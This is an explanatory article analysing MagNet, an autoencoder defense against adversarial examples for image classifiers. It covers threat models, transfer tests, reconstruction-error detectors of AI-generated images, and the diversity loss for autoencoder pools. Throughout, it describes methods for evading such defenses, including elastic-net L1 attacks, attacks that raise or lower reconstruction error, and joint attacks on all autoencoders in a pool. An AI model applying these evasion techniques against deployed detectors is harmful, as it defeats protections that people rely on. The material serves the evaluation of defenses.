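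In the two-pixel example, whether there is a dip depends on the detector's threshold. An attacker who starts from (0.6, 0.6) and ignores the defense gets past the reformer only beyond (0.3, 0.7), where the pixels differ by 0.4. Suppose real images vary a little around the diagonal, so the detector needs a threshold above zero. If the threshold is 0.3, the detector rejects every image on this path that the reformer can't correct, and there is no dip. If it is 0.5, images whose pixels differ by 0.4 to 0.5 get past both. The classifier's score for these images runs from −0.8 to −1.05, so an attack with κ = 0.9 would succeed, while one with κ = 0.5 or κ = 1.5 would fail. The range of images that get past both depends on how good the reformer is and how many ordinary images the defender is willing to reject.

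Lu and colleagues used the published designs and training settings but could not reproduce the published results, and they found a much deeper dip. On MNIST, accuracy fell to about 90% between κ = 10 and κ = 20. On CIFAR-10, 52% of the Carlini–Wagner examples made at κ = 20 got past the whole system. Widening the autoencoders from 3 filters per layer to 256 made the dip shallower on both datasets, and on MNIST the gain was largest for κ between 5 and 25. Adding the divergence detectors on MNIST kept accuracy above 96% at every confidence they tried, but lost some ordinary digits, as described above. The detectors and the reformer therefore do share the work, but how well they do so depends a lot on the particular networks, and an attacker can choose a κ where the defense is weakest.

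The reconstruction error also depends on the attack's direction. A high-confidence example has a large error if the attacker ignores the autoencoder and pushes straight off the manifold. The image (0.50, 0.48) defeats the reformer without a large error, and an attacker can search for such images by adding the detectors' scores to the attack's loss, as Carlini and Wagner did.

### Reconstruction error and AI-generated images

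Researchers now also use reconstruction error to tell AI-generated images from photographs. Many image generators are latent diffusion models, which produce a compact hidden representation and then turn it into a picture with the decoder of an autoencoder. In *AEROBLADE*, Ricker, Lukovnikov and Fischer (2024) found that such an autoencoder copies generated images more accurately than real ones. They think this is because generated images already lie on the manifold of pictures that the decoder can produce, while photographs do not. A low error therefore suggests that an image is generated, whereas MagNet flags inputs with a high error as adversarial.

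AEROBLADE measures the error with LPIPS, a distance based on the internal activations of an image classifier. It runs the image through several generators' autoencoders and takes the smallest error, since the right autoencoder should make the best copy. Without any training, it reached a mean average precision of 0.992 (1 is perfect) on images from seven generators. The method can do much worse in other tests. In *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?*, Zhou and Wang (2026) tested a version with one autoencoder on seven generators, some of which were not latent diffusion models. Its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random fake as more suspicious than a random real image, ranged from about 0.74 to 0.83 depending on how they resized the images and which classifier LPIPS used.

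*Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer, August 2026) tested attacks on three such detectors, AEROBLADE and two successors, HFI and RDD. The successors correct for images that are easy to copy simply because they contain little detail. The attacks used 300 images generated by Midjourney, Flux and Stable Diffusion 3.5, and 100 photographs. Each detector could use the autoencoders of Stable Diffusion 2, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux separately, or use all three and take the smallest error as the score.

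The attacker altered only the generated images, trying to make them harder to copy. One attack moved the encoder's hidden representation as far as possible from that of the original image. The other directly increased the LPIPS distance between the altered image and its copy. Both ran for 20 steps and could change each pixel value by at most 1 to 10 brightness levels out of 255.

With a limit of 3 or 4 levels, AUROC fell to 0.5 or below, which is no better than guessing. The direct attack was stronger but more visible. At 3 levels, both attacks had a structural similarity of about 0.96, where 1 means identical images, but the LPIPS distance from the original was about 0.38 for the direct attack and 0.24 for the other. Light JPEG compression helped the detectors slightly, but heavier compression did not.

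Demchenko and colleagues also made the altered images with one of the three autoencoders and tested them on detectors that used each of the others. The attacks still worked, though they worked best when the attacker and the detector used the same autoencoder. Detectors that used only the Stable Diffusion 2 autoencoder resisted the attacks best, whichever autoencoder the attacker had used.

This counts against reconstruction error as a security measure, but it is only indirect evidence about MagNet. These attackers had to raise the error, and almost any change that moves an input off the data manifold may raise it for several autoencoders at once. An attacker facing MagNet has to keep the error low while changing the label.

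Jiang, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Fragile Reconstruction*, come closer to that problem because they attacked in both directions, altering real images to look generated and generated images to look real, by at most 8 levels per pixel. When they knew the detector, the accuracy of AEROBLADE and two other methods fell to nearly 0% on test sets that were half real and half generated. The attack could therefore lower AEROBLADE's error on real images as well as raise it on generated ones.

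They then tested the same kind of examples on detectors that used a different method and different training data. Average accuracy was between 49% and 52%, because the detectors tended to put every image in the same class. That makes them useless, but it also means the attack mostly transferred in only one direction. This was a harder test than transferring an attack between two of MagNet's autoencoders, which share training data and often a design.

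Jiang and colleagues also tried a defense that resembles a reformer. It adds noise to each image, then removes the noise with a diffusion model before the image reaches the detector. This cut the three detectors' accuracy to between 51% and 63% even on unaltered images, because it erased the small differences they rely on. MagNet avoids this problem by running its detectors on the input before the reformer changes it.

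## What the attacker is assumed to know, and tests with an unaware attacker

A threat model states what an attacker wants, knows and can do. In MagNet's threat model, every attacker knows the target classifier's structure, parameters and training procedure, and attackers differ only in what they know about the defense. Meng and Chen call them white-box, gray-box and black-box attackers, but other researchers use the same terms for different attackers, which makes MagNet's results easy to misread.

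### MagNet's three attackers

The white-box attacker knows the defense's parameters. The gray-box attacker knows the defense's structure, its training images, the number of passes through them, and everything else about the defense except its parameters. This attacker can train a copy of the defense, but the copy will have different parameters because training starts from random values. Meng and Chen define the black-box attacker only as someone who does not know the defense's parameters.

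By that definition, a gray-box attacker is also a black-box attacker, but the experiments distinguish the two more clearly. For the tests they call "blackbox", Meng and Chen ran published attacks on the classifier alone and then gave the altered images to MagNet. This attacker behaves as if no defense existed, so "unaware" is a better name.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) criticizes researchers for often using a single term, such as "black-box", for several threat models. It lists what a defender might reveal or keep secret instead of redefining the terms. The list covers the model's architecture and weights, the training algorithm and data, and the randomness in the running system (either the values drawn or only their distribution). If the weights are secret, a threat model should also state whether the attacker can query the system,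 and whether queries return all the logits or only the top label. The table uses this list to describe MagNet's attackers.

| What the attacker has | Unaware ("blackbox" tests) | Gray-box | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's architecture, weights and training | yes | yes | yes |
| Defense's architecture | no | yes | yes |
| Defense's training algorithm and data | no | yes | yes |
| Defense's weights | no | no | yes |
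| The autoencoder that the defender picks | no | no | yes, in the experiment |
| Queries to the defended system | none | not specified | not needed |

Athalye and colleagues think any convincing threat model should give the attacker at least the architecture, the training algorithm and query access. MagNet's unaware attacker has none of these for the defense. The gray-box attacker has the first two, but Meng and Chen don't say whether this attacker can send queries. Query access matters because an attacker who sees the system's answers can try many images and keep the ones that get past the defense.

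Athalye and colleagues also use "white-box" differently from Meng and Chen. Their white-box attacker knows everything about the defense except its random values, and knows only the distribution of those. Against MagNet, such an attacker would have the parameters of every autoencoder in the pool but wouldn't know which one the defender would pick.

### Other meanings of the same words

"Black-box" usually describes what an attacker knows about the classifier. *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (Morimoto, Morita and Ono, 2026) uses the term this way, for an attacker who doesn't have the model's parameters or gradients and works from its outputs. Some black-box attacks need a score for every class, and others need only the predicted label.

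MagNet's black-box attacker knows all the classifier's parameters but doesn't account for the defense. An attacker who could only query a system with MagNet installed would know less about the classifier, but would see the combined output of the detectors, the reformer and the classifier. The attacker's search for adversarial examples would therefore adjust to the defense, even if the attacker didn't know about MagNet. Neither attacker is simply stronger than the other, and MagNet's "blackbox" results don't measure how well it would resist a query-based attack.

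*DAFAR* (Liu, Yi and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar defense, whose autoencoder shares its first layers with the classifier. The paper's black-box attacker knows neither the classifier nor the defense, and its gray-box attacker knows the classifier but isn't aware of any defense. This gray-box attacker is the same as MagNet's black-box attacker, so the "gray-box" figures for the two defenses assume different attackers.

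Lu and colleagues use "black-box" in two senses. In their paper's introduction, it can mean an attacker who knows no details of the classifier, but in their experiments it means one who knows the classifier and is unaware of MagNet. They also call the second attacker "oblivious", which is clearer.

### MagNet's results against the unaware attacker

Meng and Chen tested four attacks. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes the gradient of the classifier's loss once, then moves every pixel up or down by the same amount, in whichever direction increases the loss. The iterative method takes several smaller such steps and keeps the image within a set distance of the original. DeepFool treats the classifier as linear near the current image, moves the image toward the nearest class boundary, and repeats this until the label changes. The Carlini–Wagner attack has separate versions for the L2,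 L∞ and L0 distances.

The table gives accuracy on the altered images, first for the classifier alone and then with MagNet. The limits are distances, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

| Attack | MNIST limit | Alone | With MagNet | CIFAR-10 limit | Alone | With MagNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, L∞ | 0.005 | 96.8% | 100.0% | 0.025 | 46.0% | 99.9% |
| FGSM, L∞ | 0.010 | 91.1% | 100.0% | 0.050 | 40.5% | 100.0% |
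| Iterative, L∞ | 0.005 | 95.2% | 100.0% | 0.010 | 28.6% | 96.0% |
| Iterative, L∞ | 0.010 | 72.0% | 100.0% | 0.025 | 11.1% | 99.9% |
| Iterative, L2 | 0.5 | 86.7% | 99.2% | 0.25 | 18.4% | 76.3% |
| Iterative, L2 | 1.0 | 76.6% | 100.0% | 0.50 | 6.6% | 83.3% |
| DeepFool, L∞ | none | 19.1% | 99.4% | none | 4.5% | 93.4% |
| Carlini–Wagner, L2 | none | 0.0% | 99.5% | none | 0.0% | 93.7% |
| Carlini–Wagner, L∞ | none | 0.0% | 99.8% | none | 0.0% | 83.0% |
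| Carlini–Wagner, L0 | none | 0.0% | 92.0% | none | 0.0% | 77.5% |

With MagNet, accuracy was above 99% on nine of the ten MNIST attacks and between 76.3% and 100% on CIFAR-10. In the tests at different confidence levels described earlier, it stayed above 99% on MNIST and above 80% on CIFAR-10. (Rejected attacks count as correct, so MagNet can score higher on attacks than on ordinary images.)

Several of the MNIST attacks were too weak to test the defense well. Six of the ten left the unprotected classifier at least 72% accurate. The largest L∞ limit was 0.01, or between two and three brightness levels out of 255. People can often still read a digit after changes thirty times as large, according to *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defenses. The CIFAR-10 attacks were stronger, since none left the classifier more than 46% accurate.

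Each time Meng and Chen raised an attack's limit, MagNet's accuracy stayed the same or went up. It rose, for example, from 76.3% to 83.3% when they doubled the L2 limit on CIFAR-10. An attacker who is allowed a distance of 0.50 can always stop at 0.25, so a well-designed attack should never do worse with a larger limit. Carlini and colleagues treat such a result as a sign that the attack is probably flawed. Here the attack probably used the extra distance to push the classifier further toward a wrong label, without checking whether a detector would flag the image.

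All these tests measure transfer, because the attacker made the examples on the classifier alone, and MagNet and the classifier together form a different classifier. An example that fails against the combined system didn't transfer, but another one nearby may work. In Meng and Chen's own white-box experiment, the attack found working examples for practically every image once it included the reformer.

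Still, MagNet resisted transferred examples better than distillation, which high-confidence examples from an ordinary network had broken. Meng and Chen conjectured that MagNet's results would probably generalize to attacks they hadn't tried. They also admitted that MagNet might have done well only because the existing attacks were too weak.

### The elastic-net attack

Lu and colleagues tested that possibility the next year. They kept the attacker unaware of MagNet but used a different attack, called the elastic-net attack, which one of them, Pin-Yu Chen, had helped to develop. It minimizes

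c · f(x′) + ‖x′ − x‖₂² + β‖x′ − x‖₁

where f is the same hinge loss as in the Carlini–Wagner attack and β sets the weight of the new L1 term. With β = 0, the two attacks are the same.

The L1 term favors concentrated changes, because many small changes have a larger L1 distance than one big change with the same L2 distance. It also removes small changes completely, because it pulls a pixel toward its original value equally hard at any distance, while the squared term's pull weakens as the pixel gets closer.

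The attack handles the L1 term in a separate shrinkage step. Each iteration first takes a gradient step on the other two terms, then compares every pixel with its original value. If the difference is β or less, the attack restores the original value. If the difference is larger, the attack moves the pixel toward the original value by β and clips the result to the range from 0 to 1.

Suppose three pixels start at 0.50 and β = 0.1. If the gradient step moves them to 0.54, 0.42 and 0.85, the shrinkage step returns the first two to 0.50 and reduces the third to 0.75. Over many iterations, most pixels stay at their original values, and the attack changes only the few that affect the classifier most.

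Lu and colleagues attacked 1,000 correctly classified images from each dataset. They tried four values of β between 0.001 and 0.1, and confidence levels up to 40 on MNIST and 100 on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, 10% of the L2 examples got past their copy of MagNet, compared with 90.2% of the elastic-net examples. On CIFAR-10, the rates were 52% and 79.8%.

The success rate on MNIST rose with β, the weight of the L1 term. At the best confidence level for each β, it was 10% with no L1 term, 46.2% at β = 0.001, 87.8% at β = 0.01 and 90.2% at β = 0.1. This is good evidence that the L1 term caused the increase.

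It is less clear why the attack beats MagNet. Lu and colleagues argue that it drops changes to unimportant pixels, which makes the remaining changes more effective. That explains why the changes are concentrated, but not why an autoencoder fails to undo them. Meng and Chen's results already contained a hint that concentrated changes are harder to defend against. The L0 attack, which also concentrates its changes in a few pixels, was the only MNIST attack that beat MagNet more than 1% of the time.

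The size of the changes may also have helped. On CIFAR-10, the best elastic-net examples had a smaller average L1 distance than the L2 attack's examples (2.9 versus 3.7) but a much larger L2 distance (0.81 versus 0.13). Size alone isn't enough, though, because an L2 attack with a higher κ also makes larger changes, and MagNet's detectors then catch more of them. (The distances reported for MNIST can't be right. In most of the elastic-net rows the L1 distance is smaller than the L2 distance, which is mathematically impossible.)

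#### Strengthened versions and the failed replication

Lu and colleagues then tried to strengthen MagNet. Adding the two divergence detectors to the MNIST version cut the elastic-net attack's best success rate from 90.2% to 55.6%, at the cost in ordinary accuracy described earlier. Wider autoencoders had helped against the L2 attack, but against the elastic-net attack they made things slightly worse, at 94.3%. Both changes together gave 66.3%. On CIFAR-10, where MagNet already had the divergence detectors, wider autoencoders raised the attack's best rate from 79.8% to 93.7%. (For the three MNIST variants, the paper's text gives lower approximate rates of 40%, 70% and 50%. The figures here are the best across all the settings in its tables.)

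They also trained autoencoders to minimize the mean absolute error instead of the mean squared error, in case the squared error had made MagNet resistant only to L2 attacks. These autoencoders stopped the L2 attack but remained vulnerable to the elastic-net attack.

All these figures come from copies of MagNet that Lu and colleagues trained themselves, and these copies did not reproduce the published results. Lu and colleagues thank Dongyu Meng for explaining the training procedure and suggesting the changes used in the strengthened versions. Meng's help makes it less likely that they set the defense up badly.

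A weak copy of MagNet may still explain part of the CIFAR-10 result, since the L2 attack also did much better against the copy than against the original. It is a poor explanation of the MNIST result, because the copy stopped at least 90% of the L2 examples there. It also doesn't fit the results for the wider CIFAR-10 autoencoders, which resisted the L2 attack better than the default ones but were more vulnerable to the elastic-net attack.

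Carlini and Wagner had assumed an attacker who knows that the defense uses autoencoders. Lu and colleagues conclude that an attacker doesn't need to know even that. This is mostly right, but the attack success rates they highlight are the highest across all the confidence levels they tried. MagNet was most vulnerable at medium confidence, and an attacker who knew nothing about the defense and got no feedback from it would have no particular reason to choose a medium value such as κ = 15.

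Meng and Chen never tested an L1 attack, but it is a fair test of MagNet because they presented independence from any particular attack as one of its main advantages. Carlini and colleagues say that an attack breaks a defense only if it stays within the limits the defense's designers stated, and Meng and Chen set no limit on distance.

### Why a test against an unaware attacker is a bare minimum

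In the 2019 guide, Carlini and colleagues call defending against unaware attackers "an absolute bare-minimum" and see no justification for studying this threat model. Carlini and Wagner had used such an attacker in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* to show that some defenses failed even against it. In the guide, Carlini and colleagues regret that the paper did not make this purpose explicit, and they discourage others from citing it to support such tests.

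Researchers developed the existing attacks, and tuned their settings, on existing models, so an attack may fail against a new defense because of an obstacle that a small modification would remove. For example, PixelDefend, a defense that resembles MagNet's reformer, uses a generative model to replace each image with a more probable one nearby before classification. Its designers reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when an attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.031. They dismissed an attack on the whole system because the gradients would vanish over so many steps. Athalye and colleagues computed the gradients with a simple approximation of PixelDefend and cut its accuracy to 9%.

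One working attack is enough to break a defense, so a defender has to show that no attack works. Nobody can run every possible attack, so Carlini and colleagues want defenders to look for the ones most likely to succeed against their design. For MagNet, that means attacks that take the detectors and the reformer into account, since attacks that ignore both reveal little about the defense's weak points.

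They also apply this argument to research with no real attacker in mind. Some people study adversarial examples to learn how badly a system can fail in unusual conditions. If a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. A deliberate search is much more likely to find one, but only if it searches the system people will use.

Liu and colleagues concentrate on the unaware attacker because, in practice, confidentiality and product packaging make it hard to get full information about commercial software and its defenses. That is a reason to consider attackers who lack the parameters, but not a good reason to assume that attackers won't suspect a defense, especially when designs such as MagNet and DAFAR are public. If Lu and colleagues are right, an attack may succeed even when the attacker doesn't suspect a defense.

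Carlini and colleagues still recommend transfer tests in their guide, because some defenses only make gradients useless to an attacker. An example made on a separate, undefended model can get past such a defense, since the attacker never needs the defended system's gradients. They suggest testing high-confidence examples made on the undefended model and examples that fool several models at once. They also recommend checking that these attacks succeed less often than white-box ones. MagNet passes that check, because the white-box attack on its reformer worked almost every time. Its good results against the unaware attacker therefore don't seem to come from hidden gradients.

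Failing a test with an unaware attacker is strong evidence against a defense. Athalye and colleagues examined a method that detects adversarial examples from the distances between an input and its neighbors. They found that it missed high-confidence examples even when the attacker was unaware of it, so they didn't need to design a special attack. Passing such a test is much weaker evidence that a defense works, as MagNet's results on L2 and L1 attacks show.

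### MagNet as a baseline in 2025 and 2026

Carlini and colleagues also ask researchers to report an older defense's accuracy under the strongest later attack. For MagNet, that would be less than 1%, under Carlini and Wagner's attack. Recent papers still compare new methods with MagNet in tests where the attacker is unaware of the defense.

*Provable Adversarial Detection* (Kaul, Babar and colleagues, 2026) compares a new detector with several baselines, including MagNet. The new detector rounds each pixel up or down to a nearby prime number, using a secret bit for each pixel to choose the direction. It then compares the image's neighbors after rounding with its neighbors in the classifier's internal representation. In tests with thirteen standard attacks on a CIFAR-10 classifier, the new detector's accuracy at telling adversarial from ordinary images ranged from 85.7% to 98.0%. MagNet's accuracy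 ranged from 44.4% to 81.0%, and on ten of the attacks it was below 58%, close to what guessing would give on an even mix of the two. With a vision transformer, a newer type of classifier, MagNet's F1 score was 0.02 or lower on all six attacks tested.

These figures count only detection, so the comparison leaves out the reformer, which is half of the defense. An undetected adversarial example is not counted as a success for MagNet, even if its distortion is small and the reformer would have restored its label.

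Kaul and colleagues acknowledge that adaptive attackers routinely bypass detectors like MagNet, and they designed two adaptive attacks against their own method. These attacks reduced the method's accuracy to between 84% and 90% on three datasets of small images. They call the attacks white-box, but the attacker knows the architecture but not the secret bits, which is closer to what MagNet calls a gray-box attacker.

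Morimoto and colleagues compare their method with baselines that include MagNet's reformer but not its detectors. They assume that a detector has already flagged an image as adversarial, and they try to recover its original label by attacking it again until the label changes. Since most attacks stop just past a border between classes, the next label is usually the original one. The reformer's figures come from a 2022 paper by Ching-Yu Kao and colleagues, in which it restored the right label on 50% to 76% of MNIST examples, depending on the attack, and on 45% to 73% of CIFAR-10 examples. Morimoto and colleagues' method restored at least 99% on both datasets.

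The attacker was again unaware of the defense. Morimoto and colleagues made their examples using the classifier alone, and even the attacks they call black-box queried the classifier but not the step that corrects labels. They cite guidelines on evaluating defenses for their choice of varied attacks, but report no attack designed against their own method. Such an attack might start from their CIFAR-10 results, where the method restored only about 12% of the labels when FGSM targeted the fifth most likely class. Those changes to the images were large, and the method did much better against more careful attacks with the same target, so an attacker would have to get the same effect with less distortion.

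In *TopoReformer*, which develops MagNet's idea of a reformer, Kumar and colleagues cite Lu and colleagues' finding that small L1 changes can bypass this type of defense. They also tested their own system against attackers who knew about it. However, the attacks they list don't include an L1 attack, so it remains unclear whether their reformer has the same weakness as MagNet's.

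## The argument for a randomly chosen autoencoder, premise by premise

An attacker who has the reformer's parameters can defeat it, so Meng and Chen try to keep the attacker from knowing which reformer an image will meet. The defender trains a pool of autoencoders in advance. While MagNet is running, it picks one of them at random for each session, each set of test images or even each single image. The argument for this has four steps:

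1. The attacker cannot predict which autoencoder the defender will use.
2. An adversarial example made on one autoencoder rarely works on another.
3. The attacker therefore has to make examples that fool every autoencoder in the pool.
4. This becomes infeasible as the pool grows and its members become more diverse.

Meng and Chen give the argument twice, in slightly different forms. When they describe the design, they assume that the choice is unpredictable and that attacks rarely transfer between autoencoders. They conclude that the attacker must fool the whole pool, and add that a larger and more varied pool makes this harder. When they introduce their experiment, they assume that the attacker cannot feasibly fool every possible defense. They don't argue for that assumption in either place. They raise as a "key question" how to find many autoencoders between which attacks rarely transfer,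 and answer it with a training method and one experiment instead of a theory.

### Predicting the choice

A defender can make the choice unpredictable with any good random number generator, as long as the attacker has to commit to an image before learning the result. But the attacker can still guess, and with eight autoencoders the guess is right one time in eight. If the defender picks only once per session, a correct guess holds for every image in that session.

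### Training autoencoders to differ

It is harder to make sure that attacks rarely transfer, because autoencoders that learn the same task from the same images may share weaknesses. Meng and Chen start the autoencoders from different random weights, then train them together with the loss

L(x) = Σᵢ MSE(x, aeᵢ(x)) − α Σᵢ MSE(aeᵢ(x), ā(x))

where aeᵢ is the i-th of n autoencoders, ā(x) is the average of their n outputs, and α is a positive number. The first sum is the usual reconstruction error. The second measures how widely the outputs spread around their average, and because the loss subtracts it, disagreement between the autoencoders makes the loss smaller. Meng and Chen say that this term penalizes resemblance, and Wiyatno and colleagues describe it the same way in their review.

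That is true of the second sum alone, but not of the loss as a whole. The MagNet paper doesn't contain the following derivation, which takes only a few lines. Each autoencoder's error splits into two parts:

x − aeᵢ(x) = (x − ā(x)) + (ā(x) − aeᵢ(x))

Squaring both sides and adding up over all the autoencoders produces the squares of the two parts and a cross term, 2(x − ā(x)) · Σᵢ(ā(x) − aeᵢ(x)). The cross term is zero, because deviations from an average always add up to zero. Dividing the rest by the number of pixel values gives

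Σᵢ MSE(x, aeᵢ(x)) = n · MSE(x, ā(x)) + Σᵢ MSE(aeᵢ(x), ā(x))

and putting this into the loss gives

L(x) = n · MSE(x, ā(x)) + (1 − α) Σᵢ MSE(aeᵢ(x), ā(x))

The disagreement now has a plus sign in front of it whenever α is below 1. With α = 0, which amounts to training each autoencoder separately, the loss penalizes disagreement at full weight, since autoencoders that all copy x well also resemble each other. Meng and Chen used α = 0.2, which reduces the weight to 0.8. Training therefore still penalizes disagreement, only a fifth less than before. (The derivation needs squared errors. Wiyatno and colleagues print the loss with unsquared distances, for which it fails, but the original specifies the mean squared error.)

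Suppose two autoencoders copy a pixel whose brightness is 0.50. If both output 0.52, their squared errors add up to 0.0008 and they don't disagree, so the loss is 0.0008. If one outputs 0.48 and the other 0.52, their squared errors still add up to 0.0008, but their disagreement is also 0.0008, so the loss is 0.0008 − 0.2 × 0.0008 = 0.00064. If both output 0.50, the loss is zero. The diversity term reduces the loss from errors that the autoencoders don't share by 20%, but the loss is still lowest when they agree perfectly.

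The identity behind this derivation dates from the 1990s. Reeve and Brown (2018), in *Diversity and degrees of freedom in regression ensembles*, call it the ambiguity decomposition and study negative correlation learning, a training method whose loss has the same form as MagNet's apart from a factor of n. Researchers developed that method for ensembles, which are groups of models that average their outputs. Disagreement among the models is useful because errors in opposite directions cancel in the average. MagNet uses one autoencoder at a time, so the classifier receives the full error of whichever one the defender picked.

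A larger α would not solve the problem. At α = 1 the loss does not depend on disagreement. Above 1 it rewards disagreement, but Reeve and Brown report that any such value makes the models' weights grow without limit. If nothing restricts the outputs, two autoencoders can output 0.50 + d and 0.50 − d for the pixel above, which keeps their average exactly right, and lower the loss forever by increasing d. For α from 0 to 1, where training is stable, the loss never rewards disagreement overall.

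Values just below 1 have a related problem. In *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion*, Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues (2023) trained ensembles on four tables of numerical data while varying the weight on diversity. The models' disagreement stayed fairly low for most weights and rose sharply as the weight approached 1. At 1, roughly half of the disagreement came from constant shifts, where one model's predictions were always a little too high and another's a little too low. The individual models also became poor, which would matter more for MagNet than for an ensemble.

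MagNet would gain little from autoencoders whose outputs differ only by a constant. Adding the same amount to every pixel of an autoencoder's output doesn't change how that output responds to changes in the input, so an attacker follows much the same gradient. In the two-pixel example from the section on the reformer, suppose one reformer outputs the average brightness plus 0.01 and another outputs the average minus 0.01. Their outputs differ on every image, but an attacker can defeat both reformers by lowering both pixels by the same amount.

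Conversely, the three reformers in that example (a plain copy, the average, and 2a − b) have identical outputs for every ordinary image, so their diversity term is zero, but they respond to attacks very differently. The term compares outputs on training images, which are ordinary apart from the slight noise that Meng and Chen add for CIFAR-10. It doesn't measure the autoencoders' gradients or the errors they make under attack, and whether an adversarial example transfers depends on both.

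### The eight-autoencoder experiment

Meng and Chen tested the idea on CIFAR-10 with eight autoencoders of the same design, with eight filters in each hidden layer. They trained the eight separately for three passes through the training images, then together for ten more with the loss above. The white-box result described earlier comes from this experiment, which left out the detectors and set κ to 0. Meng and Chen made adversarial examples against the classifier with each autoencoder in turn as the reformer, and tested every set on all eight.

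| Reformer that MagNet used | Accuracy on the adversarial examples |
|---|---|
| The one the attack used | 0.0% to 0.1% |
| Any of the other seven | 90.5% to 94.1% |
| A random pick from all eight | 80.3% to 81.7% |

The last row follows from the other two. Accuracy averages 92.6% over the 56 pairs in which the attacker and the defender used different autoencoders. A random pick avoids the attacked autoencoder seven times out of eight, so the expected accuracy is 7/8 × 92.6% = 81.0%. The reported figures for a random pick also average about 81.0%.

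Meng and Chen summarize the experiment as a rise in accuracy from 0 to 80%. The attacker still succeeds 19% of the time, and about two thirds of these successes are lucky guesses about which autoencoder is in use. A larger pool would make lucky guesses rarer, but about 7% of the examples work on an autoencoder the attacker didn't use. If that rate stayed the same, accuracy would be 86.8% with 16 autoencoders and 91.7% with 100, and it could never exceed 92.6%.

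These accuracies are higher than the 89% the same reformers achieved on ordinary test images. The most likely explanation is that the attack started only from images the system had classified correctly, though the paper doesn't state this.

The experiment is evidence that transfer can be rare. Only about one example in fourteen transferred, even though all eight autoencoders had the same design and training images. The reason is less clear, because Meng and Chen report no results for values of α other than 0.2, which they say they chose empirically. Without a comparison at α = 0, nobody can tell whether the diversity term helped or whether different random starting weights would have been enough.

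The choice of κ = 0 also favors the defender, since examples with no margin are the least likely to transfer. Meng and Chen kept κ at 0 because MagNet relies on its detectors to catch high-confidence examples, and they had removed the detectors. That is a fair reason not to test κ = 40, but a reformer has to handle examples with a small margin without the detectors' help, and a test at κ = 1 or κ = 5 would have shown how quickly the protection weakens as κ increases.

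*Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016), which MagNet cites, found that transfer depends heavily on the size of the change. The researchers attacked five classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. When the changes averaged less than 2 brightness levels out of 255 (as a root mean square), the examples fooled the network they were made on but transferred poorly to the others. With changes of about 23 levels, the other networks classified only 5% to 39% of the images correctly.

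The Carlini–Wagner attack typically needed an L2 distance of 0.33 on an undefended CIFAR-10 network, or about 1.5 levels per pixel value. The comparison is rough because the datasets and networks differ, but it suggests that Meng and Chen tested transfer with changes so small that poor transfer was likely anyway.

The elastic-net attack of Lu and colleagues is more damaging evidence, although they didn't test a random pool. They made adversarial examples using only the classifier, and these usually got past their copy of MagNet. An attack that works without information about any autoencoder presumably doesn't depend much on which one the defender picks.

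### Secret parameters and a random pick

The argument merges the protection of keeping the autoencoders' parameters from the attacker with the protection of keeping the attacker from knowing which autoencoder the defender will pick. A defender can have the first alone by keeping a single autoencoder secret, or the second alone by publishing the whole pool and picking from it at random.

Meng and Chen define the gray-box attacker by the first kind of protection in their paper and by the second in the slides from their talk. In the slides, the attacker "knows possible defenses", and the exact defense becomes known only at run time.

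The experiment doesn't quite fit either definition. It was a harder test for MagNet than the paper's definition requires, because the attacker had the actual weights of an autoencoder in the pool, which the paper's gray-box attacker wouldn't have. But it was easier than the definition in the slides, since the attack used only that one autoencoder and an attacker who knew all the possible defenses could have used all eight.

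The results still give a rough idea of how much each protection helps against an attack on a single autoencoder. A gray-box attacker's self-trained copy would be about as similar to the defender's autoencoder as two members of the pool are to each other, so the 92.6% figure is a reasonable estimate for this case.

| Attacker has | Defender uses | Protection | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The autoencoder's weights | That autoencoder, always | None | about 0% |
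| The whole pool's weights | A random pick from eight | Random pick | about 81% |
| Only a self-trained copy | One secret autoencoder | Secret parameters | about 93% (estimate) |
| Only a self-trained copy | A random pick from eight secret ones | Both | about 93% (estimate) |

By this estimate, a single secret autoencoder does better than a random pick from a known pool of eight, and adding a random pick to secret parameters gains nothing on a single attempt. The pool would be useful mainly if the parameters leaked, or if an attacker could gradually learn how one fixed autoencoder behaves. Against the gray-box attacker that the paper defines, nearly all the protection comes from secrecy. The defender needs an autoencoder that differs from the attacker's copies, which doesn't require the autoencoders in the pool to differ from one another.

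Carlini and Wagner advise researchers who claim gray-box security to make adversarial examples on a copy of the specific defense, not only on the unprotected classifier. Meng and Chen did only part of this. Their attack included a reformer but left out the detectors and the rest of the pool.

### From fooling one autoencoder to fooling all of them

Even if examples made on one autoencoder rarely work on another, the attacker doesn't necessarily have to fool the whole pool. An example that fools six of the eight autoencoders succeeds three times in four, which is enough for many attackers. If the parameters are secret, though, fooling every autoencoder the attacker has isn't enough, because the example still has to transfer to the defender's autoencoders, which are different.

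The experiment also tested only one way of making adversarial examples. The attack looked for the smallest change that would fool one autoencoder, without trying to make the result work on others. Since these examples failed to transfer, an attacker should try another method, such as increasing the margin or attacking several autoencoders at once.

A joint attack is simple to set up. At each step, the attacker passes the image through all eight reformers, runs the classifier on each result, adds up the losses and follows the gradient of the total. Each step takes about eight times as much computation as in an attack on one reformer, so an attack of 10,000 steps needs 80,000 passes through a reformer and the classifier instead of 10,000. That is still feasible, and the computation grows only in proportion to the size of the pool.

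A large pool protects the defender only if examples that fool every member are very rare or need too much distortion. Adding an autoencoder can never make a joint attack easier, since every example that fools the larger pool also fools the smaller one. It may not make the attack much harder, though, as the two-pixel example shows.

The attacker starts from the image (0.6, 0.6), and the pool consists of the plain copy, the average and the 2a − b reformer. The smallest successful attack on the 2a − b reformer lies just past (0.56, 0.62) and fools neither of the others. The smallest successful attack on the plain copy lies just past (0.54, 0.62) and also fools the 2a − b reformer, but not the average. The image (0.49, 0.50) fools all three, although the first two results alone might suggest to a defender that the pool is diverse. Its distance from the original is 0.149, barely more than the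 0.141 needed to fool the average alone.

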